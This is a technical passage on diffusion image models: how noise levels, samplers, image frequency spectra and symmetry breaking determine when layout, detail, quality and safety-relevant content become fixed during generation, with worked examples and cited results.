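# When a diffusion model settles the layout, content, quality and safety of what it generates

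## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what it means for a choice to be fixed

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over a series of steps, usually a few dozen. The image's layout, objects and style, and the qualities that make people like it or make it harmful, emerge at different times during this process. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as running from coarse structure to fine detail. The timing matters to anyone who wants to train a model on human preferences, or to catch a harmful image before it is finished and perhaps turn it into something else. But researchers use words such as "decided" for several different measurements, which can give different results for the same image.

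### Mixing in noise and taking it out

To train a diffusion model, developers take finished images, add noise to them, and have the network learn to undo the damage. A common recipe in current image models is rectified flow, which blends image and noise along a straight line. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used it for the image model Stable Diffusion 3. They write the blend as

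x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

where x_0 is the finished image and ε, the noise, is an array of the same size filled with independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The number t is the noise level. It is 1 for pure noise and 0 for the finished image, and at t = 0.75 the blend holds a quarter of the image and three quarters of the noise. Generation runs from 1 down to 0, so early steps have high noise and late steps have low noise.

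For each training example, the computer samples an image with its caption, a fresh array of noise and a value of t. The network receives x_t, t and the caption, and outputs a velocity v. Training pushes v towards ε − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend x_t, and the network's inputs don't identify which pair did. The output with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of ε − x_0 over all those pairs, weighted by their probability.

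A sampler is the procedure that calls the network step by step to generate an image. It begins with pure noise and repeatedly moves a short distance Δ against the velocity:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·v

The steps have to be short because v is only accurate near the current point. In *The paradox of diffusion distillation* (2024), Sander Dieleman explains that the predicted direction points towards the centre of a region of plausible images. Each step shrinks that region a little, so the direction changes.

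In most current models, x_0 is a compressed version of the image, called the latent, not an array of pixels. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) lists three parts of these models: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, the denoising network, and an autoencoder that converts between latents and pixels. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 3 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores 16 values at each position, so a 1024×1024 colour image becomes a latent with a twelfth as many numbers. Anyone who wants to look at an intermediate state has to decode it first.

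The network receives the prompt at every step, but according to *Generative Models* (2026), images sampled with the prompt alone often match it poorly. Most models therefore add guidance, an extra push at each step towards the prompt. In the usual form, classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, write this as

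v_guided = v_prompt + (g − 1)·(v_prompt − v_empty)

With g = 1 the sampler adds nothing extra, and with g = 4 it adds three times the difference. Reversing the sign pushes the image away from an unwanted concept. Some models, such as FLUX.1-dev, are trained to imitate the guided output in a single run and take g as an input.

### The clean-image estimate

At any step the velocity also gives a preview of the finished picture. The noising formula can be regrouped as x_t = x_0 + t·(ε − x_0), which means that x_0 = x_t − t·(ε − x_0). Partway through a run nobody knows the true ε − x_0, but v is its average over everything that could lie behind x_t. Putting v in its place gives the average finished image:

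clean-image estimate = x_t − t·v

This requires no extra run of the model, since the sampler has already computed v. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) misprints the formula, with the predicted noise in place of the velocity. The predicted noise is x_t + (1 − t)·v, and subtracting t times that from x_t gives the correct estimate multiplied by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, every value in the estimate would be a tenth of what it should be.

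Early in a run the estimate is blurry because it is an average of many possible images. For example, if a single pixel is black (−1) in half of all images and white (+1) in the other half, Bayes' rule gives its estimate as tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²). If the noisy pixel has the value 0.5 at t = 0.9, the estimate is 0.06, almost exactly mid-grey, and the chance that the finished pixel is white is 53%. The same value at t = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.76 and an 88% chance of white. Every finished pixel in this example is black or white, so the grey comes only from averaging the two.

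Whole images work the same way. If a dog could still end up facing left or right, the estimate shows a faint smear of both dogs. At t = 1 the state holds no information about the image, and Esser and colleagues note that the best prediction is then the mean of the data. For a given prompt, that is the mean of every image that fits it. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) contrasts this single average with the situation at somewhat lower noise, where the plausible images may fall into several separate clusters. Guidance deliberately exaggerates the velocity, so the estimate computed from a guided velocity is a useful preview but no longer a true average.

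### Where the randomness comes in

The step rule above is deterministic, so the same starting noise, prompt and settings always produce the same image. The starting noise comes from a seed, a number that initialises the random number generator. In *Learning the integral of a diffusion model* (2026), Dieleman describes a one-to-one map between starting noises and finished images, connected by paths that never cross.

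A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step and removes slightly more of the predicted noise to compensate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this correction for rectified-flow models in *Flow-GRPO*. They needed it to train a model by trial and error, because a deterministic sampler produces no variation beyond the seed. In theory, over many runs, both samplers give the same distribution of noisy states at every noise level, but with a stochastic sampler each individual image depends heavily on the noise added along the way as well as on the seed.

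*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) tested this with a small face-generating model and a 250-step stochastic sampler. Runs with the same injected noise but different starting noise produced nearly the same face, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). When the injected noise differed, the similarity was 0.02.

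Duan and colleagues found something close to the opposite with deterministic samplers on four large models. They split the starting noise into a coarse part (the averages over 2×2 blocks) and a fine remainder. Then they redrew one part, kept the other, and compared the early estimates of the clean image with those from the original run, after subtracting what all seeds for that prompt share. The cosine similarity stayed between 0.86 and 0.98 when they redrew the fine part, but it fell to within 0.04 of zero, and the original composition was lost, when they redrew the coarse part.

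The starting noise can determine nearly the whole composition or almost none of it, depending on the sampler. The face experiment is probably near one extreme. A sampler that injects less noise should let the starting noise determine more of the image.

### Three clocks

Three common ways to say when something happens in a run are the step number, the share of steps done, and the noise level. Most samplers space their steps unevenly over noise levels, so these measures are not interchangeable.

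The usual adjustment comes from Esser and colleagues, who reasoned as follows. Suppose an image is one flat colour across n pixels. Averaging the noisy pixels recovers the colour with an error of t/((1 − t)·√n), so doubling the width and height halves the error at the same t. A larger image therefore needs more noise to hide the same content. Setting the errors at two sizes equal gives a shifted noise level

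t' = s·t / (1 + (s − 1)·t)

where s is the square root of the ratio of pixel counts. Going from 256×256 to 1024×1024 pixels would make s equal to 4. Real images are not flat, however, so the team had people compare pictures made with different shifts. The raters strongly preferred shifts above 1.5 and cared less about differences among the higher values, and the team settled on 3.

With s = 3 the formula becomes t' = 3t/(1 + 2t). An evenly spaced t of 0.5 turns into 1.5/2 = 0.75, so half of all steps take place above noise level 0.75. For a run of 40 steps it works out like this:

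| Steps done | Share of steps done | Noise level, evenly spaced | Noise level, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When a choice settles at noise level 0.9, a quarter of the steps are done, although the state is still nine tenths noise. In a four-step run, the first step goes from pure noise to that level.

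Step numbers are the hardest measure to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues train with 10 steps and generate with 40, so their fifth training step has the same noise level as step 20 of generation. The share of steps is easier to compare, but the noise level it corresponds to still depends on the shift. In *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), the shift for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 ranges from 2.5 to 4.5, which puts the halfway point between t = 0.71 and t = 0.82. The schedule can fail altogether for very large images. *TIDE* (2026) describes a 4096×4096 case where the default rule kept the first 27 of 28 steps close to t = 1 and left almost all the denoising to the last one.

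Noise level is the safest of the three, but it is still imperfect because, by the flat-colour argument, a large image at t = 0.9 reveals more about its coarse content than a small one at the same t.

Authors also count time in opposite directions. *CLaW* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX with noise at time 0 and the image at time 1, the reverse of Esser and colleagues. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also reverses the direction used in Flow-GRPO, the method it builds on. *GRAFT* (2026) covers two diffusion models for text that count time in opposite directions, and reads one at time 0.20 and the other at 0.72. With noise at time 1 for both, those times are 0.80 and 0.72, which are much closer. Emmerling and colleagues use x_0 for the starting noise.

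Some models also use a different blend. For any mixture a·x_0 + b·ε, the equivalent rectified-flow noise level is t = b/(a + b), because dividing the mixture by a + b leaves the proportions of image and noise unchanged. For example, *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) uses x_0 + σ·ε and measures from σ = 7.9 down to 0.1, which is t = 0.89 down to 0.09 on the scale used here.

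### Preference and safety as attributes of an image

To find out what people like, researchers show them two images made from the same prompt and record which one they choose. The two images and the choice form a preference pair. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to score an image for a prompt, so that the image people chose tends to get the higher score. PickScore, the reward model that Liu and colleagues use, gives a single score that mixes visual quality with how well the image fits the prompt. Esser and colleagues instead asked their raters separate questions about prompt following, visual appeal and spelling. In this report, the preference-relevant attributes are the ones those questions cover: whether the objects, their number, colours and positions match the prompt, whether any lettering is correct, and how attractive and free of defects the image looks.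 The safety-relevant attributes are nudity and sexual content, graphic violence, hateful imagery and other content that a provider would refuse to show.

### Readable, committed, changeable

An attribute of an image can be "fixed" at a given step in three senses. It is readable if someone can predict its final outcome from the state at that step. It is committed if nearly all fresh continuations from that state share it. It is no longer changeable if altering the prompt, the guidance or the state from that step on can't change it.

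An invented example shows how these differ. A stochastic sampler generates an image from the prompt "a man at a bus stop with something in his hand", and in this run the object turns out to be a knife. At each of four noise levels, a researcher continues the run 12 times with fresh noise, applies a knife detector to the clean-image estimate, and tries changing the prompt to "a man holding a phone" for the remaining steps.

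| Noise level | Continuations with a knife | Detector on the estimate | Result after the prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 of 12 | no better than chance | phone |
| 0.85 | 12 of 12 | no better than chance | phone |
| 0.65 | 12 of 12 | nearly always right | phone |
| 0.45 | 12 of 12 | nearly always right | knife |

At 0.85 the knife is committed but not yet readable, because the detector picks up only a dark blur in the man's hand. The knife stays changeable until somewhere between 0.65 and 0.45. A safety system that waits for this detector to find the knife and then swaps the prompt can work only between those two levels, but one that stops the run can do so at any later point.

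An attribute can also be partly predictable before it is committed. If 9 of every 12 continuations contain a knife, a good predictor will be right three times out of four, which may be enough for a warning. With a stochastic sampler, it cannot do better from the state alone, because the outcome also depends on noise the sampler has not drawn yet.

A deterministic sampler removes that limit. The seed and the prompt fix everything before the first step, so 12 continuations from any state give 12 copies of one image. By that count every attribute is committed at t = 1, but a detector applied to the estimate at that point has only an average of everything that fits the prompt to work with. We can therefore say when an attribute is fixed only after specifying what is varied, which could be the noise injected from a certain step on, part of the starting noise, the prompt, or even the number of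 steps. Duan and colleagues show FLUX.1-dev changing a person's identity and the colours and layout of an image when it takes 4 steps instead of 50 from the same starting noise.

For this reason, interpreting a published claim about when a model "decides" requires knowing what was measured. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) compares the running clean-image estimate with the final image and treats their similarity as a measure of how much is already decided. Duan and colleagues make a similar comparison for separate bands of coarse and fine detail, so both papers measure what is readable. Khilar measures commitment by restarting generation from unfinished images and counting the outcomes.

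Khilar's resampling test continues one intermediate state several times with fresh noise and counts how often the attribute agrees. The cut-off for "nearly all" varies by paper. Khilar requires at least 11 of 12 restarts to agree, at that noise level and at every lower one, while *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass* (2026), which studies a physics problem, uses a probability of 0.9. For a perfect model, the share of continuations that end in some class equals the probability of that class given the noisy state, so the pixel with value 0.5 at t = 0.5 would turn out white in 88% of continuations.

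The noise-and-regenerate test takes a finished image, adds fresh noise up to a chosen level, denoises it again, and checks which attributes survive. It needs no access to the original run, so it also works on photographs. Khilar explains that a stochastic sampler with a perfect model is the noising process in reverse. A generated image with fresh noise added is then statistically the same as an intermediate state from a run that ended in that image, so the two tests should find the same rate of agreement on average. With an imperfect model or a deterministic sampler, their results can differ.

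## Predicting from image frequencies which steps set layout and detail

Diffusion models tend to produce large shapes before fine detail, mostly because of how photographs differ from noise. Photographs vary far more at large scales than at small ones, while the noise varies equally at both. A moderate amount of noise therefore hides the detail but leaves the layout visible. Generation gradually removes noise, so the layout appears first. Comparing the strength of the image and the noise at each scale also gives the noise level at which features of that size should appear, which researchers can check against real runs.

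### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a direction, a strength and a spatial frequency k, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. At k = 1, a single cycle spans the whole image, like a bright sky above dark ground. At k = 100 in an image 512 pixels wide, each cycle is about 5 pixels across, the scale of hair or small print. A pixel grid can hold frequencies up to half its width in pixels, so the limit here is 256. Several of the papers below instead use the discrete cosine transform, which serves much the same purpose.

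The power of a pattern is its squared strength, and the power spectrum is the average power at each frequency k, taken over all directions and usually over many images. Esteves and Makadia (2026) note in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* that the power spectrum of natural images falls roughly as k^−α, with α close to 2. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, fitted α = 2.454 to a sample of photographs and suggests that smooth man-made objects explain the excess over 2. Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, found almost the same exponent, 2.449, in 100,000 images at 512×512 pixels. With an exponent of about 2.45, a tenfold increase in frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 280.

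Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same power at every frequency. If P(k) is the power of the clean image and the noise has power 1, the blend at noise level t has average power

(1 − t)²·P(k) + t²

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCTdiff*, prove a version of this for diffusion processes in general. The first term dominates at low frequencies and the second at high ones, so a plot of the noisy spectrum slopes down and then goes flat. Raising t lifts the flat part, which then covers more of the slope, starting from the high-frequency end. On average, adding noise therefore works like blurring. Dieleman credits Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022), with first applying this analysis to diffusion models.

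### The noise level at which a frequency emerges

The signal-to-noise ratio at frequency k is the first term divided by the second:

SNR(k, t) = (1 − t)²·P(k) / t²

Dieleman counts a frequency as detectable once this ratio reaches 1, and says that the choice of 1 is quite arbitrary. Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for t gives √P(k) / (√P(k) + 1). If the power is C/k², the frequency emerges at

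t* = √C / (√C + k)

If √C = 100, k = 1 emerges at 100/101 = 0.990, k = 10 at 100/110 = 0.909, and k = 100 at 100/200 = 0.5. A sampler with ten evenly spaced steps goes from 1.0 to 0.9 in its first step, so everything up to k = 10 emerges within that step. These are only about a thousandth of the wave patterns in a 512×512 image, but they contain most of the broad arrangement of light and dark. With the shift of 3 described earlier, the noise range from 1.0 to 0.9 takes up a quarter of the run.

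The constant C grows with the size of the image. If the width and height double, √C in the example becomes 200, and k = 10 emerges at 0.952. Xiao and colleagues use the spectrum to derive the same shift formula as Esser and colleagues.

Each frequency is recovered gradually, however, not all at once at t*. If the strengths of the patterns follow independent normal distributions, the clean-image estimate at frequency k contains a fraction SNR/(1 + SNR) of the full variance, which is exactly half at t*. In the example, k = 10 goes from 10% recovered at t = 0.97 to 90% at t = 0.77. With power C/k², one frequency reaches 90% just as the frequency nine times higher reaches 10%. The steps of a run therefore overlap heavily in what they recover, and only widely separated frequencies are recovered clearly one after the other.

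A stricter criterion moves the answer a long way. Xiao and colleagues start from the velocity that a perfect network would predict, and ask how far it is from the bare noise at a given frequency. While the mean squared gap stays below a tolerance δ, the frequency has nothing useful to offer. They obtain

t_k = 1 / (1 + √(δ / (P(k)·(1 + P(k) − δ))))

With their default of δ = 0.01 and the spectrum they measured for the image model FLUX.1-dev, the frequency k = 32 becomes active at t = 0.85, when the model can start to recover detail of that size. For the same frequency, the threshold of 1 gives t = 0.34, by which point the model has recovered half of that detail.

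The relation also holds only on average over many images, so a single table of emergence levels is wrong for many individual images, and by enough to affect quality. Esteves and Makadia show one picture that a standard noise schedule destroys by the halfway point because it has so little low-frequency power, and another that the first tenth of the schedule barely changes because it has so much fine detail. They fitted a separate spectrum and schedule to each training image. For generation, when no image exists yet, they predict a spectrum from the class label. On 256×256 ImageNet pictures, their small model scored a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.42 with 256 steps, against 1.68 for the same architecture with a standard schedule and 512 steps. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

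### Spectra of the latents that current models use

The spectrum of latents need not match that of pixels. Xiao and colleagues measured the latents of FLUX.1-dev, which share an autoencoder with the model Z-Image, on 100,000 images of 1024×1024 pixels. They fitted P(k) = 203.62·k^−1.9155. For 512×512 pixels the fit was 3745.46·k^−2.4493. Putting both into the threshold-1 formula gives these emergence levels:

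| Frequency k | Worked example, √C = 100 | 512×512 pixels | FLUX latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.18 | above the limit of 64 |

The worked example overstates how much the first step recovers. With ten even steps on the measured pixel spectrum, the first step recovers frequencies up to about k = 5, and k = 10 emerges only in the third. In FLUX latents, every frequency emerges at even lower noise, partly because a latent has far fewer positions than the image it represents. With a shift of 3, k = 1 emerges after about 17% of the steps, k = 10 after 66%, and the finest latent frequency, k = 64, after 92%.

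The latent spectrum is also flatter, and the spectrum of older latents may be flatter still. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports an exponent of about 1.29 for latents with four channels (four values at each position). At that exponent, one frequency reaches 90% recovery when the frequency 30 times higher reaches 10%. A latent 64 positions wide only has frequencies from 1 to 32, so almost all of them would be emerging at the same time.

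In *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a family of FLUX-type autoencoders they trained with different numbers of channels. The latents all had more high-frequency power than pixels, and the excess grew with the number of channels, which developers have been increasing to get sharper reconstructions. A common training penalty that pushes latents towards a normal distribution increased the excess further. If the spectrum were completely flat, noise would erase every frequency at the same rate, and there would be no coarse-to-fine order.

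The same team also found that deleting the highest frequencies from a picture's pixels hardly changed it, but deleting them from its latent quickly damaged the decoded picture. High latent frequencies must therefore hold more than fine visible detail, which makes it harder to translate findings about latents to images. The team then fine-tuned the autoencoder so that a shrunken latent decodes to a shrunken image. Generation became smoother and more clearly coarse-to-fine in the runs they show, and FID on ImageNet fell by 19%.

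*Spectrum Matching* (2026) argues that the spectrum of latents should follow a flatter power law than that of natural images, and finds that the latents of one recent autoencoder, VA-VAE, come close to a power law with an exponent lower by 1. *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) analysed a face autoencoder whose latent spectrum oscillates strongly and has no clear decline, so its frequencies have no usable order. The emergence formula therefore needs the measured spectrum of the particular autoencoder. Even then, it predicts when patterns emerge in the latent, which is only a rough guide to the picture.

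### Tests on real generation runs

All of this describes an ideal denoiser, and a trained network could behave differently. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) tested this by tracking the variance of each frequency through the runs of a small model trained on 32×32 images. The model restored the frequencies at the rates set by the noising process, low ones first.

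Xiao and colleagues also tested their formula by intervening during generation. At each step, they replaced every frequency the formula classed as still inactive with the original starting noise, scaled to the current noise level. If the formula is right, this should not harm the image. For tolerances δ up to 0.001, they saw almost no difference from normal images. Around δ = 0.05 the images became visibly blurry, and at larger values they showed ghosting and a "SCHOOLBUS" sign lost its first letter.

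Their formula turns those tolerances into noise levels. On the FLUX latent spectrum, it withholds the finest frequency until t = 0.90 for δ = 0.001 and until t = 0.55 for δ = 0.05. Under the threshold-1 rule, this frequency emerges only at t = 0.21. Models evidently use fine detail well before it is half recovered, so the rule poorly estimates when the steps that matter for detail begin.

The team mainly wanted to save computation by starting with a small latent and enlarging it once finer frequencies become active. A 12-step run of FLUX.1-dev that began at half the width and height was 5.8 times as fast as the normal 50-step run. It scored 1.059 on the reward model ImageReward, against 1.095 for the 50-step run and 0.981 for a 10-step run at full size throughout. On GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear, the three runs scored 0.655, 0.698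 and 0.647, in that order. Leaving fine frequencies out of the early steps evidently reduces overall appeal only a little. The drop from the 50-step run is larger on GenEval, but the two runs also differ in their number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

The measurements in *Disentangling Dual Image References in Frequency Aware Diffusion Models for Personalized Generation* are too ambiguous to confirm the coarse-to-fine order. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) recorded average brightness and average gradient, a measure of how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, along a 50-step run. Brightness was 120.9 at one end and 119.5 at the other, while the gradient was 59 at one end and 234 at the other. They describe the gradient as rising during generation, as it should if detail arrives late. But the value of 59 is for timestep 0, which is the finished image elsewhere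 in the paper, so by that numbering the gradient falls from 234 to 59. We would expect a fall if they measured the noisy states themselves, because noise makes neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The steady brightness is weak evidence too, because averaging over a whole image cancels most of the noise at any step.

### When the order changes or disappears

Coarse-to-fine generation depends on power falling as frequency rises, which may not happen in sound. Dieleman averaged the spectra of speech and music recordings and found a peak around 300–400 Hz, with no power law. Noise added to these waveforms still hides the weakest frequencies first, but those are not necessarily the highest. A power law appeared when he converted the recordings to mel-spectrograms, which are picture-like charts of loudness by pitch and time, and took the spectrum of those.

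Falck and colleagues nevertheless list audio among the kinds of data that follow a power law, alongside images, video and protein density maps. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Falck's team uses "power law" loosely, for variance that drops by orders of magnitude as frequency rises. A spectrum that peaks at a few hundred hertz could fall this way over most of its range and still rise below the peak. Below the peak, though, Dieleman's curve implies the reverse order of generation.

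Falck and colleagues changed the noise with a process called EqualSNR, which gives the noise at each frequency the same variance as the images have there. Low frequencies therefore receive stronger noise than high frequencies, and the signal-to-noise ratio is equal across all frequencies at every step. A model trained to reverse this process generates coarse and fine structure together.

They tried EqualSNR because of a weakness in the usual method. A standard stochastic sampler draws each new state from a normal distribution, which is accurate only if the step removes little noise relative to the signal. Standard noise wipes out high frequencies within a few steps, so the approximation is worst for those frequencies. On 32×32 images, in the step closest to the finished image, the error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.018 for a high frequency and 0.00031 for a low one. With EqualSNR,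 both were close to 0.0001.

For a fair comparison, the team matched each EqualSNR model to a standard one with the same average signal-to-noise ratio at every step. They did this in two ways, once by adjusting EqualSNR to the usual schedule and once by adjusting the standard process to an EqualSNR schedule. The FID scores after 1,000 steps were:

| Dataset | Usual schedule: standard | Usual schedule: EqualSNR | EqualSNR schedule: standard | EqualSNR schedule: EqualSNR |
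|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA faces, 64×64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| LSUN churches, 128×128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

The paper describes EqualSNR's performance as on par with the standard process. EqualSNR scored as well or better throughout the first matching, but clearly worse on faces and churches in the second. The two methods' best scores are almost equal on CIFAR-10 and churches, while the standard process's best score is better on faces.

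EqualSNR had a consistent advantage in fine detail. The team trained a simple classifier to tell real from generated images using two numbers that summarise the high-frequency part of the spectrum. It was right 62–65% of the time for the standard model and about 52% for EqualSNR, where guessing would score 50%. In another test, the training images had 46 to 50 white pixels scattered on black. The standard model generated too many white pixels on average, while EqualSNR generated the right number.

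This work seems to show only that good small images don't require the coarse-to-fine order, though Esteves and Makadia cite it as evidence against the coarse-to-fine account itself. The team's own measurements confirm that standard models follow the order. The experiments stop at 128×128 pixels and use no text prompts, so it is still unknown whether a large text-to-image model could do without the order. A reversed process, which should produce fine detail first, failed in numerous experiments, although the team could not rule out that some model might learn it. The usual timing of layout and detail is therefore partly a design choice, and changing the noise will change it.

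### Frequency is not meaning

Layout depends mostly on low frequencies, and sharp edges and legible text mostly on high ones, as *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) states. But a frequency's power is a poor guide to its importance to a viewer. A knife that fills a 16×16 patch of a 512×512 image covers less than 0.1% of the pixels. Replacing it with a phone would barely change the power spectrum, but could determine whether a provider shows the picture. Lettering and hands pose the same problem. Ning and colleagues list handwriting, fingerprints and medical images among the tasks that need more attention to high frequencies, even though their method normally discards the highest ones to save effort.

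Predictions from the spectrum can also be too late for small objects, because the spectrum averages power over the whole picture, while an object's contrast is concentrated in one place. Suppose a patch of n pixels differs from a plain background by 1, half the range from black to white. By the flat-colour argument, the noise left after averaging over the patch equals that difference at t = √n/(√n + 1), which is 0.94 for a 16×16 patch and 0.80 for a 4×4 patch. Stripes as wide as those patches have frequencies of 16 and 64, and by the measured pixel spectrum they emerge later, at t = 0.67 and 0.27.

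This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the object's location is known in advance and the background is plain. Still, a trained network can make use of how edges and objects are concentrated in one place, which a calculation on separate frequencies ignores. That may partly explain why withholding fine frequencies harmed images so much earlier than the threshold of 1 would suggest. It also means that a small object could be detectable, at least as a blob, while the frequencies that identify it are still mostly noise.

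The emergence formula is also limited by its assumption of normal distributions, under which every wave pattern settles gradually and independently, and the image never has to become one thing or another. Real images come in distinct kinds, such as a dog facing left or a dog facing right, and a run can settle on one within a short range of noise levels that the power spectrum alone does not predict.

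## Predicting when the model commits to one kind of image

Two runs of a diffusion model that pass through almost the same state can end as a panda and a seashore, even though the denoising network's output changes smoothly with its input. At high noise, the state sits near a stable balance point between the two outcomes. As the noise falls, that point becomes unstable, and small differences between the runs grow. Similarly, hot iron has no overall direction of magnetisation but takes one on as it cools. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and their methods predict the noise level at which it happens in a diffusion model.

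### One valley becomes two

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, worked out a simple case in which the data are a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability. This is the black-or-white pixel from earlier, whose clean-image estimate is tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²). A stochastic sampler moves the state in a predictable direction and also adds fresh noise. The predictable movement is like rolling downhill on a landscape.

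At high noise, the landscape has one valley, centred on zero. The estimate is close to mid-grey whatever the state, so a state pushed to either side soon returns to the centre. As the noise falls, the estimate responds more strongly to the state. Its slope at zero is (1 − t)/t², which is 0.12 at t = 0.9 and 2 at t = 0.5. Eventually the pull towards the colour the state is already closer to outweighs the pull back to the centre, and zero becomes the top of a hill with a valley on each side. Raya and Ambrogioni calculate that this happens when the image multiplier is √(√2 − 1), or about 0.644, in a blend where the squares of the image and noise multipliers add up to 1. That is t = 0.54 on the scale used here.

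Noise injected well before the split dies out, and noise injected well after it leaves the state in the same valley. Near the split, the instability amplifies the noise. Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that the outcome depends almost entirely on the noise injected around that point.

That explanation doesn't apply to deterministic samplers, which inject no noise. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (Bozorgnia, 2026) shows that for the same two points, the deterministic push drives the state away from zero at every noise level. So one valley never splits into two, and the sign of the starting noise already determines the colour.

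Raya and Ambrogioni also looked for the split in models trained on five sets of small images, up to 64×64 pixels. They skipped the first part of each run and started from plain noise at a lower noise level than usual. As they skipped more steps, FID stayed roughly constant and sometimes improved, then rose sharply past a certain point. In 10-step runs on CIFAR-10, a late start from a Gaussian distribution lowered FID from 43.35 to 28.77. A simple approximation therefore seems able to replace most of what the earliest steps do, at least for small images. But FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show when a single run commits.

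### The noise level of the split

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, predicted when the split happens for data with two classes and tested the prediction by resampling. They measure time differently from this text. At their time τ, the state is e^(−τ)·x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2τ))·ε, so τ is 0 for the finished image and grows without limit as noise replaces it.

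Let Λ be the variance of the data along the direction that separates the classes. At time τ, that variance has shrunk to Λe^(−2τ), while the variance of the noise is close to 1. The noise blurs the two classes together once these are about equal. In reverse, generation separates the classes at a time τ_S, which the team calls the speciation time (they write it t_S):

Λe^(−2τ_S) = 1

The equivalent noise level is

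t_S = √(Λ − 1) / (1 + √(Λ − 1))

This gives 0.91 for Λ = 100 and 0.63 for Λ = 4, so large differences settle earlier than small ones. The condition is nearly the signal-to-noise threshold of 1 from the previous section, applied to a difference between classes instead of a spatial frequency. If the noise variance is not rounded up to 1, the result is √Λ/(1 + √Λ), which gives 0.91 and 0.67. Biroli and colleagues note that the 1 on the right-hand side is a convention.

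The resampling test continues each state twice and records φ, the fraction of pairs that end in the same class. φ is 1 near the finished image and falls to 1/2 at pure noise. At the transition it is about 0.775, which means many runs are still undecided. If every state had the same odds, this value would correspond to an 87% chance of one class and a 13% chance of the other.

The exact formula for two equally common points shows how gradual the change is:

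| Agreement φ | Noise level, Λ = 100 | Noise level, Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 97% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 99.8% | 0.77 | 0.40 |

In both columns, the ratio of noise to image, t/(1 − t), falls by a factor of 4 as agreement goes from 60% to 97%. For Λ = 100, this happens between roughly steps 5 and 15 of a 40-step run with a shift of 3. The choice is truly sudden only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, where Λ also becomes infinite.

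The team tested the prediction on five image sets, each cut down to two classes. They trained a model on each set, continued its unfinished images in pairs, and sorted the results with a classifier that was more than 95% accurate.

| Image set | Numbers per image | Λ | Predicted noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, 16×16 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.59 |
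| ImageNet, 32×32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 0.77 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 0.89 |

On all five sets, agreement rose from 0.5 to 1 around the predicted time, and the curves looked similar once the team divided time by τ_S. In the two ImageNet rows, doubling the image width and height made Λ about four times as large and moved the split from 0.59 to 0.77.

The test conditions were favourable because the models had no prompts to follow and the data contained only two very different classes, such as pandas and seashores. The direction that separates two such classes is also the direction in which the data vary most, so Λ is easy to find. A general image collection may vary most in something like overall brightness, in which case Λ has to be calculated from the groups of interest.

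Published speciation times may also refer to different events. Bozorgnia distinguishes the moment when the distribution of noisy states splits into two peaks from the slightly earlier moment when the landscape splits into two valleys. For two equally common points with Λ = 100, the two peaks appear at t = 0.91 and the two valleys at t = 0.93. With Λ = 4, the peaks appear at t = 0.67 and the valleys at t = 0.73.

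### Critical windows and a tree of choices

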